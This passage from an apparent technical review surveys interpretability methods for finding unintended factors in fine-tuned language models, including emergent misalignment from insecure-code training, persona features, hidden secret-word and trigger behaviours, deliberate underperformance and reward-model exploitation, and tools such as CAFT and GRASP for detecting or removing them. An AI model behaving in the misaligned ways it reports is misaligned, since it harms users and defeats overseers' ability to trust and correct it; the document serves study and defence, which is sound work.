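$$

where *d*ₐ is the feature's direction, *P* is the classifier's weight vector, and the bracket is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts with and without the concept. If a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the weights, and its average activation is 2.0 for nurses and 0.2 for professors, it scores 0.9. A feature that is equally active in both groups scores zero, however strong it is.

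Karvonen and colleagues then replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave Claude the five passages that activated the feature most and the five tokens the feature promoted most. Claude rated how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession, each from 0 to 4. They then ablated the high-ranking features that Claude considered unrelated to profession.

They compared the model's ratings with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean the ratings agreed on 72% of features. They calculated these figures after using cases where the ratings differed to adjust the prompt, so agreement on new features may be lower.

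They also found that the model often rated a feature 0 when it was related to the concept. When the concept is profession, this mistake leads to ablating part of the intended task, so they treated any rating of 1 or more as related. The opposite mistake would leave a gender feature in place because it also seemed related to nursing.

The automated procedure improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Newer kinds of autoencoder gave good results with a single dictionary at one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues had used dictionaries throughout the model. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter made little difference to which dictionaries did well. This agreement is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it doesn't show that the language model picked the right features in any one of them. Karvonen and colleagues also told the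 language model which two concepts to rate, so it didn't have to identify gender as an unexpected factor.

### The removal score in SAEBench

Because the filter seemed to matter so little, Karvonen and colleagues also offered a faster procedure that does without it. They train a second linear classifier to predict gender from gender labels, rank the features by their contribution to this classifier, and ablate the top ones from the original. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

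$$
S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}
$$

The three terms are the profession accuracies of the classifier after ablation, the biased classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Applying the formula to Marks and colleagues' results gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, for SHIFT and 0.44 for the neurons. Because the score uses average accuracy, it could be high even if the classifier still does badly on one group.

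Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this spurious correlation removal score one of eight measures in *SAEBench*, a benchmark they applied to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They ablated between 5 and 500 features and focused on the results for 20, a number a person could reasonably inspect. To score high, an autoencoder must have a small set of features that contains nearly all of the gender information and little of the profession information.

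This score measures how well a dictionary separates two factors when someone has labels for the unwanted one. It doesn't measure discovery, because the features are chosen using gender labels, whereas in SHIFT a person chooses them by judgement. A dictionary could score 1 with a single perfect gender feature that nobody could recognise from its examples. A low score is more informative, because if twenty features chosen with labels can't remove the confound, twenty chosen by a person without labels are unlikely to.

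Scores have improved with better dictionaries. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka autoencoders, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each approximate the activation on their own, had the best results for removal. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by how well they approximate activations with a given number of active features. Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse than other kinds on this measure, so it is a poor guide to choosing a dictionary for finding confounds.

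A sparse autoencoder uses one vector to detect a feature and another to write it back. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of the two vectors to equal 1. This raised removal scores at every setting on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training was slightly better when about 110 features or fewer were active at once, and aligned training was better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more as the autoencoder has to be more selective, but on Gemma its advantage was greatest when more features were active, which makes the autoencoder less selective and leaves a person more features to read for each activation.

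### What a dictionary can miss

In Marks and colleagues' dictionaries, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations. Part of a classifier's shortcut may be in that error term, where nobody can interpret it. Even a small error term may matter, because a factor that explains little of the variation in ordinary text can be decisive for one classification task.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next, even with the same data and settings. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine several autoencoders because earlier work found that any one captures only a limited subset of the features available in the activations. They train them either from different random starting points or in sequence, each on what the previous ones failed to capture. They report that these combinations remove spurious correlations better than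 a single autoencoder. If a search without labels finds nothing in one dictionary, that is therefore weak evidence that there is no confound. Using several dictionaries gives better coverage but adds more features to read, and autoencoders trained from different starting points will partly duplicate each other.

Even a factor that the dictionary represents may be spread over several features. *SAEBench* measures one form of this, feature absorption, which is a side effect of the penalty on using many features. When one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by having the "pig" feature also represent "mammal". The "mammal" feature then responds to every mammal except pigs. Similarly, a feature that seems to mean "female" might not activate on "née", because a more specific feature covers that word. Ablating only the general feature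 would then leave part of the shortcut in place.

Dictionary size also affects this. Gadgil and colleagues note that smaller autoencoders tend to learn broad features and larger ones more specific features. In a large dictionary, a political slant might be spread over hundreds of features for particular politicians, newspapers and phrases, each with too small an effect to pass a threshold like the 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used. A small dictionary might have a feature for politics in general but none for the slant.

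The best way to choose features also seems to depend on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated features in Gemma-2-9B to reduce its demographic stereotypes. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions. The model could still recognise the demographics of names afterwards, which is encouraging for repair. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by their correlation with the demographic worked better. Someone who doesn't yet know the bias therefore can't know which method will suit it.

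Simpler methods compete well with sparse features once a particular bias is suspected. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.) reports that baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks. A linear probe for gender needs gender labels, so it can't find an unknown factor, but it is an easy way to check a suspected one. The case for sparse features therefore depends on their ability to suggest factors that nobody had thought to label. The biography experiment tests this only with gender, which a list of pronouns would also have revealed.

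Another drawback is that someone has to train dictionaries for each model before the search can begin. Marks and colleagues could use dictionaries trained on ordinary text because they had frozen the language model. After full fine-tuning, a dictionary trained beforehand may have no feature for anything new that the model has learned to represent.

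## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

We can see more directly what fine-tuning changed by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their activations. Much of the research using this method concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Their data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues,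 Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but framed it as teaching material. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, that model did not become broadly misaligned, so learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause broad misalignment.

This is why emergent misalignment can be read as a confound, with the malicious character behind the insecure-code examples as the unintended factor. In the control, the character is a teacher, who does no harm on other subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the model as a mixture of such characters, or personas:

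$$
P(y\mid x)=\sum_{p}P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *p* is the persona. Suppose a malicious persona would give harmful answers to 60% of questions about money, and the usual assistant never would. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability from 0.1% to 20%, the share of harmful answers to these questions rises from 0.06% to 12%, even if no training example mentions money.

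The control supports this account but doesn't isolate the effect of malice, because a teaching frame also changes the wording of the examples, and form alone can affect misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that changing the format of several datasets while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

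### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that the model simply generalises from its training data to similar prompts. To test this, they measured how far the base model's activations for 822 prompts from real chats were from its average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the answers to closer prompts were more harmful. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They reported the best layer for each combination and averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts at a layer fixed in advance would probably be weaker.

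They then instructed unmodified models to act evil, as an example of a true change of persona. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, but it was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B. The Olmo figure is about the same as the −0.65 for Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code, so for that model, at least, the test doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

A persona also needn't appear equally often on every prompt. Its probability, *P*(*p* | *x*), depends on the prompt, so it could rise most on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues' results are good evidence against a persona that takes over completely, but not against one that appears only on some prompts. Other work confirms that the effect is uneven. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment usually spread most when the evaluation task matched the fine-tuning task. In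 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

*ContextLift* (2026) also treats a form of emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation, but here the unintended factor is the context. It studies models that, after a defence has been applied, misbehave only in contexts that resemble their fine-tuning data. These models have learned to associate such contexts with misaligned answers. General safety data doesn't break the association because it never pairs these contexts with good answers, so *ContextLift* adds examples that do.

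A third group of explanations attributes the effect to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested each explanation on different data and models, so nobody can yet compare them properly. As controls for 12 of the 13 harmful datasets in their own benchmark, they fine-tuned models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it rather than the subject or the act of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues also scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which kinds they showed. "Misalignment" may therefore cover several factors, which makes it harder to say what a method should recover.

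### Ablating unwanted concepts during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for the factor and then trains the model without it. It starts with an ordinary fine-tune. One version uses principal component analysis to find the directions that account for most of the variation in how the activations changed, and another uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Someone interprets these directions and picks out the ones that don't belong to the intended task. A second fine-tune then starts from the base model, with each unwanted direction *v* (a vector of length 1) projected out of the activations *h*:

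$$
h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v
$$

During this training, the model can't use anything along *v* to reduce its loss, so it has to learn the task some other way.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give these results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The first column leaves out incoherent answers, and the second is the share of coding tasks that the model completed with insecure code, as intended.

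| | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The base model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. Ablating the principal components therefore removed seven-eighths of the misalignment and kept 83% of what the model had learned about the task, while ablating the sparse features removed 40% and kept 88%. These figures suggest that the misalignment can be separated from the task learning, though not completely. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with random directions ablated, which would show how much of the reduction comes from hampering fine-tuning in general.

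Gilligan-Lee and colleagues class CAFT as a labelled method, but it doesn't need a bias label for each training example. Like SHIFT, it needs judgements about a limited number of directions instead.

Casademunt and colleagues also applied CAFT to multiple-choice tasks with planted correlations. These tasks are a stricter test of recovery because the experimenters know what they planted, whereas a malicious persona is only one interpretation of what a model learns from insecure code.

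### Persona features

Wang and colleagues searched for the factor with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and then took four steps:

1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen since before the fine-tuning.
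2. They ranked the features by this rise, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each feature, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten features that made it most misaligned while at most 10% of its answers were incoherent. Subtracting these features made the misaligned models less so.
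4. They named the ten by reading the passages that activated each one most, with help from o3, another OpenAI model.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad answers in the training data more likely.

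The ranking shows why the third step matters. The toxic persona feature was tenth, so a person who looked only at the largest changes would first have read about the nine features that rose more, none of which was among the final ten.

Activation of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but Wang and colleagues had used many of the same models to select the feature, so this isn't an independent test. The results for datasets that mix good and bad examples are more impressive. The feature's activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas their behavioural test didn't detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% for misalignment on the same test.

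No single feature accounts for everything the misaligned models did. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. The model trained on insecure code was the most unusual in both its behaviour and its active features. These results agree with Domingues and colleagues' evidence that misalignment comes in different mixtures.

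The procedure uses no bias labels on the training data, but it needs prompts that elicit the problem and a grader that recognises it. To see how much depended on the prompts, Wang and colleagues repeated the first step on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 features, few enough that someone could read through them all and might well notice the toxic persona. But the steering step still requires a measure of the harm, and they say they don't know how an unsupervised version of that step would perform. They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

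### Is there one shared direction?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a single direction that different misaligned models share. They found this direction by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, which requires a judge to label the answers. According to Li and colleagues' summary, directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that ablating the direction neutralised misalignment across several fine-tunes, and they rely on this to assume that the persona takes up only one direction.

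Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers. "Aesthetic" is a set of unpopular opinions about art and music, and "as code" means they rewrote a dataset as programming tasks.

| Model | Datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical, financial | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical, insecure code | −0.04 |
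| Olmo | Financial, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical, aesthetic | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical, medical as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical, aesthetic as code | −0.12 |

The direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for odd tastes in music, in the same chat format, than to the direction for the same advice written as code. The direction seems to depend on the format of the training data at least as much as on its harmfulness.

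Some of the low similarities could be noise. If a model rarely gives misaligned answers, the average over them is unreliable, and the resulting direction will have a low cosine similarity with any other direction. But ablating a direction that was mostly noise should do very little. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.5%. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. These opposite effects are strong evidence that the direction isn't universal.

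Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that different datasets have something in common. They took GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. The model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. The health advice had therefore removed the broad misalignment more fully than the insecure coding, as we would expect if the two were separate. But the training may simply have restored the model's usual behavior, regardless of what had changed it.

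### Traces on unrelated text

The methods so far look for the factor where the model misbehaves or on the data it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used neither. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and, for each of the first five token positions *j*, averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

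$$
\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right)
$$

They turned this vector into words in two ways. First, they used Patchscope, an existing technique that inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated tokens and records which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it responded to everyday requests. When they asked the same financial-advice model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

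A GPT-5 agent then read this output, sent both models up to five prompts, and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5 against the known answer. Of the 33 test models, 20 had been implanted with false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

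| What the agent had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly contain a lot of information about the training data. It is less clear whether they identify an unintended factor, because a description of a misaligned model scored 2 if it mentioned either the subject of the data or that the advice was bad. If an agent had written only "medical advice", it would have named the intended task and missed the confound, but its description would still have counted towards the 91%. Without any prompts, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

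The best evidence that a trace can reveal more than the subject of the data comes from a single model, which had learned a preference for cats. Its training examples contained only numbers, so a person reading them could not have found the preference. But Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent correctly identified the preference without any prompts.

### The unintended factor, or whatever stayed constant

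Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme, even on unrelated text. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the component of their activations along the difference vector with the base model's. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

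Minder and colleagues then mixed ordinary text into the training data. Adding 4,000 samples of it to 40,000 fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but two other models lost much less. The traces can therefore fade while most of what the model learned remains, so their absence is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing unintended. They also found few or no traces of broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

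A property shared by every example in the dataset may be the confound, the intended task, or both. Suppose learning about medicine shifts the activations by (3, 0) and learning to give bad advice shifts them by (0, 1). The average difference is then (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the medical shift and 0.32 with the bad-advice shift. A description of this vector in words will therefore mostly be about medicine. Averaging over more text doesn't help, because both shifts are always present.

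A matched control model, trained on good medical advice, should have only the first shift, so subtracting that shift would leave (0, 1). Domingues and colleagues trained controls of this kind, but used them to compare behaviour, not activations. However, to write a control dataset that differs only in the quality of its advice, someone must already suspect that quality is the problem.

The same difficulty arises when comparing the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) counts how often the fine-tuned model favours each token more than the base model does. In one of its examples, an agent sees many drug names and concludes that the model was "Finetuned for clinical medication counseling", which again describes the subject. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for describing how models differ. Both correctly reported that a misaligned Qwen model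 gave harmful advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. For the Gemma model, they instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as less structured explanations.

The results with CAFT are another reason to distinguish traces from factors. CAFT substantially reduces misaligned behaviour, but Minder and colleagues found that it did little to remove the traces. The traces therefore seem to be at least partly distinct from the cause of the misbehaviour.

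### Models trained to describe the change

Newer methods train a language model to describe the difference in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different hidden topic only after a secret code. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On 100 new copies, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5, while a method that guessed the topic from the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. But the adapter was essentially useless on models that had learned news stories instead of hidden topics.

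In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a larger model and more varied training. They planted eight kinds of behaviour, from harmful role-play to deliberately failing at a task, and trained one adapter to report them. They tried to keep the adapter from relying on the kind of incidental trace that Minder and colleagues had found, for example by mixing in ordinary chat data and removing explicit mentions of a planted rule from the answers. On a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

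The adapter is much better at reporting behaviours than at explaining them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of a reward model, which is a model that scores answers during training. The adapter reported 16 of these behaviours, while the model reported only two on its own. The adapter never stated the reason for all of them, which was that the model was trying to score well with the reward model. It also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of responses for models that weren't deliberately underperforming, compared with 33.0% for two models that were.

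Training such an adapter requires many examples of known behaviours, so it may miss an unintended factor unlike any of them, a problem that *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes up. Activation oracles, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, can be trained without fine-tuned models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples based on the original model's activations, then applied them to fine-tuned versions without further training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so a correct answer may reveal nothing that a reader of the text wouldn't know.

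*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of models that need no labelled behaviours. The first describes an activation in words, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description, so the pair learns to produce descriptions that preserve information. When given the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's, the first model named the secret word for most of the models trained to conceal one. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than an agent that could only chat with the models, but not as well as the best existing comparison methods.

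The most informative token positions came before the user's prompt. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so the descriptions reflect a constant shift like the one Minder and colleagues measured. The fine-tuned model therefore doesn't have to generate any text, which makes the method quick to apply. But an unintended factor that appears only in response to certain prompts might not show up at those positions.

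## Identifying a hidden factor from the weight update

Averaging activation differences mixes together everything the fine-tuning examples share, so their subject matter can obscure a malicious character. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, which instead looks for the hidden factor in the language model's weight update, unlike BEE, which trains a separate linear classifier. GRASP takes the strongest component of the update, and a theorem gives conditions under which this component is the unintended factor rather than the intended task. GRASP needs no labels, but it returns a pair of directions without naming the factor.

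### From the curator's intent to the gradients

The theory starts with Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' causal graph of how the dataset was made, in which the curator's intent influences both the task and the hidden factor. Every example in the insecure-code dataset contains both the task and the factor, so comparing examples can't separate them.

The task and the factor may still push the weights in different ways. For each example *i*, training computes a gradient *g*ᵢ, a matrix of the same shape as the weight matrix, which gives the change in each weight that would best fit that example (leaving aside its sign). Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the weight update as a sum of these gradients and split each one in two:

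$$
\Delta W\propto\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,\qquad g_i=g_i^{\text{factor}}+g_i^{\text{task}}
$$

The factor part of the weight update pushes the model towards producing the factor, and the task part contains everything else. The paper justifies this split by arguing that the loss is a sum over tokens and that a model's outputs depend roughly linearly on distinct features. The split is still a modelling assumption, and the theorems hold only if it is true. LoRA trains an update for many weight matrices (448 in the paper's largest model), and the analysis treats each one separately.

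### Three assumptions

The consistency assumption is that the factor pushes every example the same way:

$$
g_i^{\text{factor}}=\alpha_i\,u_s v_s^{\top},\qquad \alpha_i>0
$$

Here the unit vectors *v*ₛ and *u*ₛ are the directions the factor reads from and writes to, respectively. Only the strength αᵢ varies between examples, with an average of ᾱ. For a persona, this means the model detects one signal in the input and shifts its output in one direction in response.

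The complexity assumption is that the task spreads over many directions. The task part of each gradient consists of a mean, μ, and noise that averages out across examples and has typical size at most τ. The mean has *r* modes of roughly equal strength, such as one for SQL injection, one for buffer overflows and one for hard-coded passwords. The mean's size, ‖μ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, so each mode has strength of about ‖μ‖/√*r*.

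The surprise assumption is that ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√*N*. A base model can already write code, so it has relatively little to learn about the task from fine-tuning. But the model assigns a low probability to a malicious programmer answering an ordinary coding request, so fitting that part of the data should require a large change to the weights.

The mathematical argument for this assumption is incomplete. A gradient can't be large when the model's predictions are already close to the data, which supports a small task gradient. But this is only an upper limit, so a model can predict the factor badly and still have a small gradient in a particular weight matrix.

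### The theorem and its proof

Let *u*₁ and *v*₁ be the top singular vectors of the weight update. Theorem 1 states that

$$
|u_1\cdot u_s|\,|v_1\cdot v_s|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right)
$$

The left side is the product of two cosines, one for the writing directions and one for the reading directions. Neither cosine can exceed 1, so if their product is at least 0.92, both cosines are too. The last term is noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows, but more data doesn't reduce the error due to the task.

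The proof traps the first singular value, σ₁, between two bounds. The first singular value of a matrix *M* is the largest value that *u*ᵀ*Mv* can take for any *u* and *v* of length 1. Trying the factor's own directions therefore gives a lower bound. Dividing by *N* and leaving out the noise, the factor contributes ᾱ, and the task can cancel at most the strength of one mode:

$$
\frac{\sigma_1}{N}\ge\bar\alpha-\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt r}
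$$

Now try the directions that actually attain the maximum, *u*₁ and *v*₁. The factor contributes ᾱ*c*, where *c* is the product of the two cosines, and the task again contributes at most one mode's strength:

$$
\frac{\sigma_1}{N}\le\bar\alpha c+\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt r}
$$

The lower bound can't exceed the upper bound, and rearranging gives the theorem. The table works through two cases.

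| | Strong factor, varied task | Weak factor, simpler task |
|---|---|---|
| Factor strength ᾱ | 5 | 1 |
| Task norm ‖μ‖ | 1 | 1 |
| Number of task modes *r* | 25 | 4 |
| Strength of each mode | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| σ₁/*N* is at least | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| σ₁/*N* is at most | 5*c* + 0.2 | *c* + 0.5 |
| So *c* is at least | 0.92 | 0 |

In the strong case, with 6,000 examples and noise of size 10 (twice the factor's strength), the noise term would lower the guarantee by about another 0.05.

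In the weak case the method may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the four task modes are perpendicular to the factor, the singular values are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the top singular direction is the factor itself. If one task mode points opposite to the factor, it cancels half of the factor's strength. The remaining singular values are then all 0.5, so the direction returned as the top one could be a task direction perpendicular to the factor.

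Taken literally, the surprise assumption makes the complexity assumption almost redundant. If ᾱ is far larger than the whole task norm, the error is small even for a task with one mode. The proof requires the factor to be much stronger than any single task mode. If the task had 400 equal modes, a factor no stronger than the whole task would still have a guarantee of 0.9.

### Factors with several directions

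A persona might need more than one pair of directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to a factor with *k* pieces, whose relative strengths run from 1 down to *s*ₖ. Leaving out the noise again, define

$$
\varepsilon=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\,s_k\sqrt r},\qquad \sin\theta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}
$$

where θ is the largest angle between the space that the top *k* singular vectors span and the factor's true space, for either reading or writing. The bound depends on the factor's weakest piece. Suppose ᾱ is 5, the second of two pieces has relative strength 0.4, and the task has 25 modes of strength 0.2. The second piece then has strength 2, ε is 0.1, and θ is at most 6.4°.

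This result is also sharper than Theorem 1 when *k* is 1. In the strong case in the table, it limits each angle to 2.4°, so the product of the cosines is at least 0.998, compared with 0.92 under Theorem 1. In the weak case, ε is 0.5 and the bound again guarantees nothing.

When the hidden factor has several components, the theorem recovers the space they span but not the individual axes. For a persona that combines sarcasm and malice, each recovered axis could mix the two traits, and separating them would require labels or further assumptions.

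To choose *k*, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for a gap in the singular values. If the assumptions hold and ε is below 0.5, the first *k* values belong to the factor, and the next one is smaller. They choose the *k* with the largest log-gap:

$$
\hat k=\arg\max_{j\le k_{\max}}\;\log\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_{j+1}}
$$

If the singular values are 5, 2, 0.2 and 0.2, the ratios between successive values are 2.5, 10 and 1. The second ratio is the largest, so *k* is 2. Because the rule always returns some *k*, they advise checking that the same gap recurs across weight matrices, random splits of the data or nearby checkpoints. They advise against applying the theorem without a stable gap.

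Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that the first singular value was on average 2.3 times the second for their medical dataset and 2.8 times for their political one. Later ratios were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the rule would give *k* = 1. The first ratios are still much smaller than the ratio of at least 24 in the strong example. Under the theory, everything other than the factor must be at least as strong as the second singular value, so the bound can't guarantee an angle below 26° at a ratio of 2.3, or below 21° at 2.8. The actual angles may be smaller.

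### Preventing new reliance without ablating the factor

GRASP uses the directions in a second training run. A developer first fine-tunes the model normally and takes the top singular vectors *u* and *v* at each weight matrix. The developer then discards that fine-tune, restarts from the base model, and corrects every gradient before the optimiser uses it:

$$
g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}
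$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing. This gives the closest matrix to the original gradient that has no component along *uv*ᵀ. In a two-by-two case where *u* and *v* are both (1, 0), the correction changes a single entry:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

Suppose that entry is 2 in the base model's weights, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise it to 7. GRASP aims to keep it at 2. CAFT ablates the directions it finds from the activations. Ablating the writing direction in this way would also block what the base model already writes there. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the new correlation between the factor and the task, because the base model may have good uses for the factor itself. For example, a model that gives financial advice may need to know about politics.

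The correction is narrow, which protects the task but also means the factor could return. In the example, the 1 still lets a different input direction write along *u*, so the model could learn to produce the same persona from a slightly different signal.

By Theorem 2, the correction removes from each later gradient, up to constants, all but ‖μ‖/(ᾱ√*r*) + 1/√*N* of the factor and at most 1/√*r* of the task's mean. With 25 task modes, the second bound is a fifth, because the correction can remove no more than the strength of one mode.

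The printed proof relies on Theorem 1 here, which isn't quite strong enough to support the rate that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state. If the found pair has a cosine product of 0.92 with the factor's pair, removing the component along the found pair still leaves √(1 − 0.92²), or 39%, of the factor's length. The sharper bound from the extended theorem reduces this to about 6% and does support the stated rate.

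### How real training departs from a sum of gradients

The theory sums the gradients as if training computed them all at the base model's weights. In practice the weights change, and if the model learns a factor quickly, that factor soon stops producing large gradients. Suppose the factor contributes 5 per step to the sum for 50 steps and then nothing, while a task mode contributes 0.2 per step for 1,000 steps. Their totals are 250 and 200, so the factor's lead falls from 25 times to 1.25 times. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take their directions from the end of the first fine-tune, when this effect is largest.

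LoRA also changes the sum, because it writes the update as a product *BA*, where *A* starts random and *B* starts at zero. The first plain gradient step therefore produces an update proportional to *gA*ᵀ*A*, in which the random matrix distorts the reading direction. *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) proves that, for linear models under plain gradient descent, *B* stays within the space of the full gradient's leading singular vectors and *A* comes to align with that space. This gives some support for looking at singular vectors, but the result concerns the whole space that the task and factor occupy, not which direction within it comes first.

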